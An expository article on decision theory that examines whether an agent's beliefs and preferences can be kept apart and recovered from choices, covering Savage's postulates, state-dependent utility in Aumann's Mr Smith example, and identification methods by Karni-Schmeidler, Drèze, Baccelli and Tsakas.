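# Separating beliefs from preferences in decision theory, and what happens when beliefs shape preferences

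## What does it mean to keep beliefs and preferences apart?

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose when it is uncertain what each choice will lead to. Much of economics, statistics and philosophy relies on its standard version, expected utility theory, which describes an agent with two sets of numbers. Probabilities represent the agent's beliefs about how likely each possibility is, and utilities represent how much the agent wants each outcome. The agent's preferences, meaning how it ranks the alternatives, can then be calculated from these numbers.

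The arithmetic rests on the assumption that someone could state either set of numbers without knowing the other. A gambler, for example, could estimate a horse's chances without considering how much they want the winnings. In ordinary life, beliefs and preferences influence each other. People's hopes affect their forecasts, and people lose interest in jobs they think they will never get. Whether such cases are simply mistakes or evidence against describing beliefs and preferences separately depends on what "separate" means, and decision theorists have meant several different things by it.

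### The belief-desire picture

The everyday version of the idea is older than the mathematics. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates it with a mug of coffee in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). Someone wants coffee, believes the mug in front of them holds coffee, and drinks. The belief and the desire together cause the drinking, and they are also the person's reasons for it. Both are needed, because the desire motivates the person to drink and the belief directs them to that mug. Thoma quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 described decision theory as a systematic treatment of "well-chosen platitudes" of this sort.

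Philosophers usually credit the separation of beliefs from preferences to David Hume, who wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". For Hume, a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways: it may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. If it has neither fault, it is not unreasonable, even if the person would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger. Modern writers took from this the idea of instrumental rationality, which means choosing well by one's own aims, given one's beliefs. In *Rational Decisions*, the economist Ken Binmore (2009) remarks that the modern orthodoxy goes further than Hume by making reason the servant of a person's beliefs as well as their passions.

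Hume may be the wrong person to credit with this view, however. The economist Robert Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, points out that Hume denied that actions can be rational at all. On this reading, desires are raw feelings, not attitudes towards a statement that could be true or false, so the consistency rules that govern statements do not apply to them. The modern theory relies on consistency requirements, but Sugden (2021), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, argues that although a person whose feelings clash may be uncomfortable, it is unclear what error that person has made. Hume did allow that a belief can be unreasonable, but held that an action prompted by a false belief is unreasonable only "in a figurative and improper way of speaking".

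Hume's text supports Sugden here. Anyone who thinks that preferences must be consistent needs an argument that Hume does not supply. Hume distinguished sharply between beliefs and passions, but he also thought that they constantly affect each other. In the *Treatise*, thoughts and feelings trigger each other by association, and no state of mind lasts long.

### Acts, states and consequences

Most economists now use a framework from the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), set out in *Foundations of Statistics*, which was first published in 1954. It has three ingredients. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a rule that attaches one consequence to every state, so two acts that attach the same consequence to each state count as one act. Savage suggested calling consequences states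 of the person, as opposed to states of the world.

This vocabulary already separates beliefs from preferences. Probabilities attach to states and utilities to consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes states as the target of belief and outcomes as the target of desire. Within the framework, an agent can want only the consequences its acts would have in a state, not the state itself.

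To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each of its possible consequences by the probability of the state that would produce it, and adds up the results. If act A has consequence O₁ in state S₁, consequence O₂ in state S₂, and so on, then

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + p(S₂) × u(O₂) + …

A rational agent, by this standard, picks an act for which the sum is as large as any other.

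Savage's own illustration is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a separate dish to inspect it, or throw it away. The lecture notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* put numbers on the first two acts:

| Act | Egg good (probability 0.8) | Egg rotten (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
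|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the same bowl | Six eggs, one dish to wash: 5 | No eggs, one dish to wash: −1 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8 |
| Break into a new bowl | Six eggs, two dishes to wash: 4 | Five eggs, two dishes to wash: 3 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 |

The utilities are less arbitrary than they look. They are usually set by asking what gamble between the best and worst outcomes the agent would accept in place of a middling one, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. On the scale above, a utility of 3 for five eggs and two dirty dishes means that the cook would swap that outcome for a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst, since ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × (−1) = 3. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

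With these figures the two acts tie, so a small change can decide between them. Suppose the cook learns that the eggs are fresh and raises the probability of a good one to 0.9. Using the same bowl now scores 4.4 and using a new bowl scores 3.9. Or suppose the probability stays at 0.8 but the cook comes to dislike washing up a little more, so that both two-dish outcomes lose half a point. The new bowl then drops to 3.3 while the same bowl stays at 3.8. In both cases the cook breaks the egg into the bowl with the others, so someone watching could not tell whether a belief or a desire had changed.

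### Four things that "separate" can mean

One psychological claim is that beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state. People should base their beliefs on evidence, and they are mistaken if the world is not as they believe it to be. When one person likes coffee and another does not, neither seems to be making a comparable mistake. This difference in kind is harder to defend if wanting something turns out to be a way of believing that it is good.

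A second claim, the independence of value, is that the utility of an outcome in the table does not depend on how probable the outcome is or on which state of the world brings it about. Savage considered an apparent counterexample. A person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that there will be no water nearby. If owning the suit is a consequence, its value varies with the state. Savage answered that owning the suit is not a consequence. The consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. Their value does not change with the location of the picnic, because the location is already part of them. With consequences understood this way, Savage made the claim his third postulate.

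The same treatment works for many cases. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma discusses whether to spend a year living on a boat, and reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce. The description of an outcome is incomplete if it leaves out any circumstance that would make the agent like the outcome more or less. For instance, "a year on the boat with no storm damage" is incomplete if the agent also cares whether the money lasts.

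But the rule can be applied too freely. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, a cycle the theory forbids. The person could reply that "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are two different outcomes, which removes the cycle. If that reply is always available, no pattern of preferences could violate the theory. Thoma describes the philosopher John Broome's remedy, which is to add that some differences between outcomes are irrational to care about. But this brings back judgements about what people may reasonably want, which the instrumental view was supposed to avoid.

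It is harder to include a probability in the description of an outcome than to include the weather at a picnic. Suppose the cook minds a ruined omelet more after feeling sure the egg was good than after half expecting it to be bad. The utility of −1 in the table then changes whenever the probability of 0.8 does, so no single column of utilities works for every state of belief. One could add the cook's earlier confidence to the description of the outcome, but then the outcome would include a belief, when it was supposed to be independent of belief.

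The third claim, which may be called recovery from choice, is that an agent's choices are enough to recover its probabilities and its utilities separately. Suppose someone is offered a prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they strictly prefer the bet on heads, they presumably think heads is more likely. This inference relies on the independence of value, because the prize must be equally welcome whichever way the coin lands. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his postulates can be represented by exactly one probability function, together with utilities that are fixed except for their zero and unit. However, a forum post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, observes that one can also describe an agent's preferences with two probability functions, then mix them until it is no longer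 clear which stands for beliefs and which for values, so the mathematics alone does not force the familiar split. The post raises the possibility that the dichotomy is an accident of human evolution, without claiming that this is likely.

The final claim is that utility is stable under learning. New information changes an agent's probabilities but not its utilities for fully described outcomes. The outcomes must be fully described because new information can change how much the agent wants anything less specific. The picnicker who hears that there is no water nearby stops wanting the bathing suit, but values a swim with friends as much as before. In the standard theory, the agent updates its probabilities by conditioning, so after learning that E is true, its probability for any proposition H becomes its old probability for H given E. The theory has no matching rule for utilities because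 learning is not supposed to change them.

Some of these claims can be true of a person while others are false. If someone's tastes change after bad news, their beliefs and desires are still different kinds of state, but the stability claim is false of them. If someone cares about money more in some states of the world than in others, their bets can give a misleading picture of their beliefs, even when those beliefs are definite. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a rival to Savage's, lets an agent believe and desire the same propositions, and in general it does not recover a unique probability function from preferences. So anyone who argues against "the separation" has to specify which of the four claims they mean.

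### The fox and the grapes

Binmore treats separation as a rule of rationality, which he calls Aesop's principle. In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. Binmore's rule is that what a person wants, what they believe and what they think they can do must not depend on one another.

In Binmore's version of the fable, the fox's mistake lies in its beliefs, though the story is often told as one about people adjusting their wants to what they can get. Whether the grapes are sour is a fact about the world, and how high the fox can jump is no evidence about it. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour because they are out of reach, its opinion should change when it is given a ladder, even though the grapes are the same and it has learned nothing about them. If its opinion doesn't change, the fox will pass up a good meal because of a belief it never had grounds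 for.

Binmore uses other foxes to illustrate several more ways of breaking the principle. A fox that decides chickens must be available because they taste better than grapes has let its preferences settle what is feasible. If it judges that the grapes within reach must be ripe because it likes ripe grapes, its preferences have settled its beliefs. If it comes to like sour grapes best because the ones it can reach are probably sour, its beliefs have settled its preferences. A pessimist who expects rain because they have just lost their umbrella makes the first fox's mistake of letting what is feasible settle beliefs.

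A person's preference between an umbrella and an ice cream ought to depend on whether they think it will rain. Binmore agrees, so he restricts the principle of keeping beliefs and preferences apart to preferences of a certain kind.

### Fundamental and derived preferences

Suppose someone can take one of two lottery tickets. Each has a one in a thousand chance of winning a prize with a utility of 1,000, and a losing ticket is worth 0. Each ticket then has an expected utility of 1, so the person is indifferent between them. Now they learn that the left ticket has the winning number. Its expected utility rises to 1,000, the right ticket's falls to 0, and the person now strongly prefers the left ticket. They want the money just as much as before, because the prize still has a utility of 1,000.

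The preference for the left ticket is a derived preference, one that a person holds because of a more basic preference and a belief about how to satisfy it. The preference for having the money may also be derived, if the person wants it in order to buy a house. A fundamental preference does not rest on further preferences combined with beliefs. The usual way to look for one is to keep asking why. Binmore's character Pandora prefers an umbrella to an ice cream because it looks like rain and she does not want to get wet. Eventually she has no further reasons to give and can only say that she likes one thing more than the other.

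Binmore uses the terms "instrumental" and "intrinsic", and his test for an intrinsic preference is stricter than the definition just given. He requires that nothing relevant that might happen could change it. A preference can therefore be fundamental without being intrinsic in his sense. For example, a person may like company for no further reason, which makes the liking fundamental, but lose all pleasure in it after news of a death. The stability claim depends on how common such cases are, which is a factual question. The lottery ticket example doesn't help answer it, because the news there matters only through what the person already wanted.

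Binmore admits that it can take a lot of work to make the principle hold. Pandora has to formulate her own decision problem, and some formulations violate the principle. If her acts are weather forecasts, she must not list the states as "forecast correct" and "forecast mistaken", because the true state would then depend on her act. For the umbrella, she may have to count her states of mind as the consequences, instead of the objects themselves. Critics complain that such devices make the theory a tautology, and Binmore replies that an uncontroversial framework is what he wants. He accepts that the framework therefore cannot describe people who try to change their own intrinsic preferences by forming new habits. He also argues that in "large worlds", such as high finance, agents cannot separate their preferences from their beliefs.

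Given these concessions, the principle has two uses. It is a standard for people when we use it to criticise the fox, and it is convincing there because the fox has formed a belief without evidence. In the case of the umbrella, it is an instruction to whoever draws up the table to keep redescribing the outcomes until the dependence is gone. Even if they succeed, we learn little about whether the person in question keeps beliefs and wants apart.

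### Preferences in the head and preferences in conduct

Decision theorists also disagree about what a preference is. On the mentalist view, which according to Thoma most philosophers of decision theory hold, a preference is a state of mind that explains a person's choices. It is typically a judgement that one option is better than another all things considered. On the behaviourist view, still common in economics as revealed preference theory, saying that someone prefers a to b means only that they choose a over b, or would if they had the choice. Utilities and probabilities are then a convenient summary of a pattern of choices. Savage leaned towards the behaviourist view. He wanted to determine a person's preferences from their decisions, and objected to relying on introspection.

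The behaviourist reading is stronger than its association with an abandoned school of psychology suggests. Thoma defends it by arguing that people choose in many ways, sometimes after long thought and sometimes from habit or impulse, and that one formal theory can cover all of them if it leaves the mechanism unspecified. Researchers have applied the theory to rats and pigeons. She also argues that the mentalist reading credits people with attitudes they do not have. Everyday explanations cite a simple desire, such as the desire for coffee. The outcomes in a decision table are far more detailed, such as coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. Few people have a separate attitude to each of those outcomes. The independence of value, one of the four claims, requires this detail, but the added detail means that the table describes anyone's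 mind less accurately. Thoma does not conclude that beliefs and desires are unreal. She thinks a decision model helps an observer infer the simpler attitudes behind a pattern of choice.

Even so, the behaviourist cannot ignore beliefs entirely. Someone who drinks tea thinking it is coffee has not revealed a preference for tea. Thoma accepts that the description of the options has to fit what the agent believes about them, and calls for a limited mentalism on that point.

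The four claims mean different things to a mentalist and a strict behaviourist. For a mentalist, the difference in kind between beliefs and preferences is a substantive thesis about the mind. Whether the two can be recovered from choice is a further question, and they could be distinct even if choices did not fully reveal them. A strict behaviourist sees no difference in kind to discuss, and holds that "probability" and "utility" get their meaning from being recovered from choice. If the fox walks away from grapes that it could now reach, the behaviourist has only that choice to work with, and it is consistent with the fox either thinking the grapes are sour or no longer liking grapes. To tell which, one would have to offer the fox a different choice, such as between a chicken if the grapes prove sour and a chicken if a fair coin lands heads.

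## Can choices reveal a person's beliefs separately from their preferences?

Bets with a chicken as the prize would show what the fox believes only if it values the chicken equally whether the grapes are sour or sweet. But if the grapes are sour, the fox has nothing else to eat and might want the chicken more, so it might bet that they are sour even while thinking they are probably sweet. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that a prize's utility depends on which state of the world is actual. It is the main reason to doubt that choices can reveal beliefs and preferences separately.

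### How bets are meant to reveal probabilities

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring beliefs by bets in the 1920s and 1930s, and Savage built his theorem on the same idea. People who bet on an event are usually not trying to bring it about, so if two bets offer the same prize, the one they prefer indicates which event they think is more likely. Comparing these bets with bets at known odds gives a numerical probability. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if it rains and winning 100 dollars if they draw a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. Their probability for rain is then 0.3. Savage derived probabilities without an urn by having the agent compare bets on finer and finer divisions of the states.

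Two of his postulates support the step from bets to beliefs. P3 applies the independence of value to single events. If a person prefers prize x to prize y outright, they must also prefer getting x to getting y in the event E, when what they get outside E stays the same. P3 exempts null events, in which the person is indifferent to what they get. P4 requires a person's bets to rank events in the same way whatever the stakes. Someone who would rather win 100 dollars if E occurs than if F occurs must have the same preference when the prize is 9 dollars. Otherwise their bets could imply that they think E is more likely than F when the prize is large but not when it is small.

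### Mr Smith's bets

In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a difficult case. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), the philosopher Jean Baccelli makes Mr Smith a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has good reason to want his honest opinion. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

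Baccelli stipulates what Mr Smith believes and then checks whether the beliefs inferred from his bets match. In every version of the example, x dollars have a utility of x for Mr Smith if his wife lives. The versions differ in the utility x dollars have for him if she dies.

| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His real probability that she lives | What an observer would infer from his bets |
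|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | An impossible event is likelier than her death |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She lives with probability 2/3 |

The cautious husband would take fewer risks without his wife's support, so he values x dollars at x if she lives but at √x if she dies. He gives a 50% probability to her death and a 10% probability to her going home within the week. A bet that pays 100 dollars if she goes home within the week is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and the same bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. He prefers the first bet, so he seems to think that an early return home is more likely than her death. If the bets pay 9 dollars instead, he prefers the second, because the first is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the second is worth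 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. His preference between the bets changes with the size of the prize even though his beliefs stay the same, which violates P4.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly things and regard money as a burden. Overall he still prefers more money to less, since x dollars for certain are worth ⅔x − ⅓x = ⅓x to him. But a one-dollar bet on her death is worth −⅓ to him, while a one-dollar bet on something impossible is worth 0. He therefore prefers the impossible bet, and anyone who infers likelihood from his choices must conclude that he thinks the impossible event is more likely than her death.

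This case cannot violate P3 alone, as Baccelli claimed, because Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from Savage's other postulates, which nobody had noticed in more than sixty years. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected the statement of two other axioms and left the result intact. The other postulate that fails is the seventh, which textbooks usually introduce only for acts with infinitely many possible payoffs. It implies that if an act is at least as good as getting each payoff of a second act for certain, it is at least as good as the second act. The ascetic values a certain 100 dollars at 33.3 and a certain 0 at 0, so he should value "100 if she lives, nothing if she dies" at no more than 33.3, but he values it at 66.7. His bets are still useless as a guide to his beliefs.

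The other two cases are more worrying because Mr Smith satisfies every postulate in them. The devastated husband would not care about money if his wife died, so he sees no point in betting on her death at any odds. Savage's method therefore gives her death a probability of zero, although Mr Smith thinks it as likely as not. The method cannot tell whether a person is indifferent to such bets because they are sure the event will not happen, or because they think it quite possible but would not care what they won if it did. Baccelli also describes a foreigner who asks a local expert who will win an election. The expert expects a certain candidate to win but thinks this would be so catastrophic that no payoff would matter afterwards, so the expert's bets point to the wrong winner.

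The downhearted husband believes his wife is equally likely to live or die, and he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. A dollar if she lives is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him now, and a dollar if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to him in both cases would attribute the difference to his beliefs, and wrongly conclude that he gives her a two in three chance of living.

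### The rescaling argument

The downhearted husband's case depends on a piece of algebra that applies to everyone. Suppose a person has probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the states, and utilities U₁, U₂ and so on for the prizes received in them. Take any other set of probabilities q that is positive wherever p is. Then

p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … = q₁ × (p₁U₁ / q₁) + q₂ × (p₂U₂ / q₂) + …

The two sides are equal for every act, so they rank all acts alike. Someone with beliefs q, whose utility in state i is pᵢUᵢ/qᵢ, would therefore make the same choices as the original person. For Mr Smith, p gives his wife's survival and death 1/2 each, and the utilities are x and x/2. If q gives her survival 2/3 and her death 1/3, the new utilities are (½ ÷ ⅔)x = ¾x and (¼ ÷ ⅓)x = ¾x. Savage's method picks out this pair of beliefs and utilities because the utilities are the same in both states.

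The probability function in Savage's theorem is therefore unique only if we assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. P3 and P4 guarantee that the person's choices can be described this way, but not that the description is true of the person, and no further bet could show whether it is.

In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated the point with an example about money. In their example, tomorrow's exchange rate will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. An agent who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar at a different one of these rates and nothing at the other two. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent at every rate, the agent must give each rate a probability of 1/3.

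In yen, the same tickets pay 100 at the first rate, 125 at the second and 150 at the third. If a yen is worth the same at every rate, the agent's indifference means that 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they are .4054, .3243 and .2703. The agent now appears to think the first rate is 1.5 times as likely as the third. The agent hasn't changed, and every axiom holds on both accounts, which differ only in which prize the observer treats as constant.

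The agent probably knows which currency will buy more groceries, but this is knowledge of how much a prize is worth in one state compared with another, and an observer cannot infer it from the bets.

In *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), Baccelli shows that if utilities can depend on the state, choices reveal only that a person gives positive probability to any state in which they care what they get. An observer could attribute the same probabilities, such as equal ones for all states, to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms, and explain every difference in their behaviour by their utilities. Even a state to which Savage's method gives probability zero may have positive probability for the agent, as with the devastated husband.

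Choices reveal much more about preferences than about beliefs. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities within a state by the same number, so it does not change which prizes the person prefers in that state, the relative strength of those preferences, or the person's aversion to risk. Baccelli therefore says that choices "essentially" identify desires while leaving beliefs essentially unidentified. The exception is a state in which the person is indifferent to everything, because their choices do not show what they would want if they considered the state possible. Choices also fail to show how the value of a prize compares between states, so Mr Smith's bets do not reveal how much a dollar is worth to him if his wife lives compared with if she dies.

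Two papers from 2026 encounter the same problem in new settings. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* studies decisions whose value depends partly on what would have happened under a different decision. Observing only how a person ranks decisions within each state reveals the product of probability and utility in that state, so any other probability and utility with the same product fit the rankings equally well. The paper gets stronger results by adding comparisons across states.

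*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) studies estimation from actual data, using the choices of language models as its illustration. Choices under uncertainty can give a precise estimate of an option's expected utility but little idea of how much of it comes from belief and how much from utility, because a change in one nearly offsets a change in the other. This empirical finding does not prove that separation is impossible, but it suggests that measurement can be poor in practice even when no exact rescaling of beliefs and utilities would leave choices unchanged.

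### Is Mr Smith irrational, or only hard to measure?

Mr Smith reasons well in all four cases. He has definite probabilities and maximises expected utility, and it is not foolish to enjoy money less after a bereavement. P4 in effect requires a person's attitude to risk to be the same whatever happens. The measuring technique needs this condition to work but, as Baccelli points out, a person can plainly be rational without meeting it. De Finetti could measure the beliefs only of people who were neutral towards risk, whereas Savage's method allows any attitude to risk, as long as it stays the same whatever happens.

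This is therefore a failure of measurement, but it also weakens some arguments about rationality. Dutch book arguments, for example, are meant to show that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a person would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. These arguments rely on the bets a person accepts as a sign of what they believe, and Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility complicates such arguments.

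A strict behaviourist can deny that anything has gone wrong. If "probability" gets its meaning from choice, Mr Smith has no hidden opinion that his bets fail to reveal, and 1/2 and 2/3 summarise his choices equally well. The economists Peter Wakker and Horst Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, developed a theory that fits this view. They dropped P4 and gave each prize in each state a single value, without dividing it into probability and utility. The values still predict choices. They also allow for learning, since an agent who rules out some states can delete their terms from the sum.

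But people often want to know what someone believes for reasons other than predicting that person's bets. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, the economist Elias Tsakas (2022) gives the example of an investor who asks a property expert where house prices are heading but does not care whether the expert will buy a house. Mrs Smith is in the same position, since she might accept an operation with a two-in-three chance of survival and refuse one with an even chance.

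### Redescribing the prizes

Savage answered Aumann much as he had dealt with the picnicker's bathing suit. He argued that a consequence is something like "50 dollars and the operation has failed", rather than just a sum of money. Once the description includes what happens to Mrs Smith, the utility of the consequence need not vary with the state. In the same correspondence, which Tsakas quotes, Savage conceded that "the problem is serious" and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

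Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states. Under the new descriptions, these include an act that guarantees 50 dollars and a successful operation, even in the states where Mrs Smith dies. Nobody could offer Mr Smith such an act. Baccelli also objects that such redescription makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition. Insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money to people depends on their health, and a theory of choice should be able to express that assumption. The redescription fails as a way to measure Mr Smith's beliefs because it relies on preferences that no bet could reveal, though it may well be the right account of what he cares about.

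### Preferences between impossible options

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking for the missing information directly. In Baccelli's account of their method, Mr Smith's ordinary bets first reveal the product of probability and utility for each prize in each state. He then ranks hypothetical lotteries over outcomes such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded". Because the probability of every outcome is stated, his own opinion of the operation doesn't affect the ranking, which therefore reveals only his utilities. Dividing the products by these utilities gives his probabilities.

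For the downhearted husband, the bets show that a dollar is worth 0.5 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. The hypothetical lotteries show that a dollar counts for half as much to him after her death. Dividing 0.5 by 1 and 0.25 by ½ gives 0.5 both times, so he believes she is equally likely to live or die. The method also works for the cautious and the ascetic husbands. It cannot recover the devastated husband's belief, but it can show why. If he does not care about money even in lotteries where her death has a stated probability, his refusal to bet on her death does not reveal how likely he thinks it is. The calculation also assumes that his preferences within each state are the same in the hypothetical lotteries as in his real bets.

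The objection is that many of these preferences could never show up as choices. No one can choose between "100 dollars and the operation has succeeded" and "nothing and the operation has failed", because the outcome of the operation is already settled in each, in opposite ways. Two lotteries with the same chance of survival could be real options for a person with different beliefs, but Baccelli reports a proof that comparisons between such lotteries are not enough to separate beliefs from preferences.

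Baccelli concludes that when a person has no influence over an event, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. This is a particular problem for revealed preference theory. Economists who accept the theory also constantly make assumptions about beliefs, for instance that all the players in a game start from the same probabilities, and if Baccelli is right, they cannot base those assumptions on choices alone. It is less of a problem for mentalists, who take preferences to be states of mind. On their view, Mr Smith can have a preference between two situations that he could never choose between, and he can report it.

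### Acts that influence the state

The economist Jacques Drèze took a different approach from 1961 onwards, using cases in which people can influence the event they are betting on. Such influence usually makes beliefs harder to measure. An archer who will win 100 dollars for missing a target has a reason to miss on purpose, so the archer's eagerness to take the bet doesn't show doubt about their aim. Drèze saw that the same influence could rule out rescaled descriptions of a person's beliefs and preferences.

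Suppose the archer hits the target with probability 0.8 when trying to hit it and 0.2 when trying to miss. An observer who has seen only the first case could instead assume probabilities of 0.4 for a hit and 0.6 for a miss, with every utility doubled after a hit and cut to a third after a miss. Each product of probability and utility would stay the same, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2. But the same utilities must also fit the case where the archer is trying to miss. That would require a probability of 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 for a hit and 0.8 ÷ ⅓ = 2.4 for a miss, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

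Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a general version. No rescaled description fits if the agent's acts produce as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that no set can be made by adding or subtracting multiples of the others. The proof needs strong assumptions. Influencing the outcome must not lower the agent's utility, or must lower it by the same amount however they do it, and the utility of a prize in a state must not change from act to act. An archer who hates missing on purpose would violate both assumptions.

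Mr Smith cannot influence the outcome of his wife's operation, so Drèze's method cannot reveal how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Drèze accepted the odd implication that a person's probability for an event is well defined only when the person chooses that probability. Later writers agreed that only such cases could reveal beliefs.

Baccelli's reappraisal shows that they were wrong, at least for some people. The proof relies on different acts going with different probabilities, and this can happen without any influence. Suppose a person thinks only that the chance of success lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and judges each bet by its worst case. They value a bet on success as if success had probability 0.3, and a bet on failure as if failure had probability 0.4. The two bets involve two independent sets of probabilities, so an observer can rule out rescaled descriptions just as with the archer.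 This method fails for someone with a single definite probability who maximises expected utility, because that person uses the same probabilities for every act. The problem is thus unsolved for the kind of agent that most theorists regard as ideally rational. Even for the cautious person, it is debatable whether the range from 0.3 to 0.6 is a pure belief or partly reflects a dislike of uncertainty. Baccelli calls it an admission of failure that whether choices reveal beliefs should depend on the form and content of those beliefs.

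### Betting on something else

More recent work by Tsakas keeps to ordinary bets but changes what people bet on. In *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), Tsakas aimed only to find out whether a reported belief is too high or too low. Experimenters often pay people in chances to win a fixed prize, under rules designed to make an honest report the best one. Suppose a Democrat thinks the Democratic candidate has an even chance of winning, but would enjoy the prize twice as much if the candidate wins. The Democrat then does best by reporting 2/3 instead of 1/2.

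The experimenter then offers one more choice, between two coin tosses. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The second gives either the prize alone or the donation alone. The donation makes a Democratic victory slightly more likely, so someone who values the prize more after such a victory will prefer the first. Choosing the first shows that the earlier report was too high, choosing the second shows that it was too low, and indifference shows that it was accurate. The choice does not show how large the error is.

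Tsakas (2025) claims a full solution in *Belief identification by proxy*, published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. In his example, a man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and an experimenter wants to learn how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are an unreliable guide to her belief. But suppose he is in a drug trial, and she knows that he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, but not which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he received, so a dollar is worth the same to her in either case. The experimenter can therefore have her bet on the treatment, with one bet that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he does not.

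Suppose, to take some illustrative numbers, that these bets show she would give the drug a probability of 0.80 if he recovered and 0.40 if he did not. If r is her overall probability that he recovers, the known odds of the trial require

0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50,

which makes r equal to 0.25. That figure includes the hope she places in the drug. The probability of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial, is (0.20 × 0.25) ÷ 0.50 = 0.10. Her direct bets on recovery could have been badly misleading. If a dollar were worth nine times as much to her after his recovery, for instance, they would have suggested a probability of 0.50, because 0.10 × 9 equals 0.90 × 1.

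The algebra is similar to the archer's. A rescaled description would have to give both the drug and the placebo a 50% chance, and only her real probabilities do. Here the trial supplies the variation, so she does not have to influence anything herself.

The method relies on an assumption that no bet can test, namely that the wife has no stake in the treatment once her husband's health is settled. It therefore does not refute Baccelli's claim that choices alone are never enough. The assumption would be false if the drug had lasting side effects. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is much easier to believe that a wife does not care which pill her husband took than that she does not care whether he recovers. The proxy must also be informative about the outcome, and the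 wife must revise her beliefs by the rules of probability, although Tsakas thinks that one could correct for known departures from those rules.

A proxy can be simpler than a clinical trial. In another version, a doctor has predicted that the husband will recover, and the wife knows there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise. If she supposes that the doctor is a charlatan, her belief about whether her husband will recover is the same as her original belief.

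Experimenters could use a similar method to study wishful thinking. If people enjoy a prize more when their party wins, their paid reports will lean towards that party even when their beliefs are unbiased. Experimenters often find that people overestimate their party's chances, or their own skill, and conclude that wishes distort beliefs, but preferences like these could also explain the results. A forecast with a known chance of being random could separate the two explanations, provided that voters who already know the election result don't care whether the forecaster was any good.

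## What happens when preferences are about propositions and not outcomes?

Savage's theory requires agents such as Mr Smith to rank acts that nobody could perform. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by giving up the division into acts, states and consequences. Agents in his theory have preferences between propositions, which are descriptions of the world that can be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I go for a swim". An agent prefers one proposition to another if learning that the first is true would be better news than learning that the second is. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

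Mr Smith's attitude to money is easy to describe using propositions. "I have 50 dollars and my wife is well" and "I have 50 dollars and my wife has died" are different propositions, and no axiom requires the money to matter equally in both. He also doesn't have to rank anything he considers impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this freedom from ranking impossibilities austerity and counts it as a main advantage over Savage's theory.

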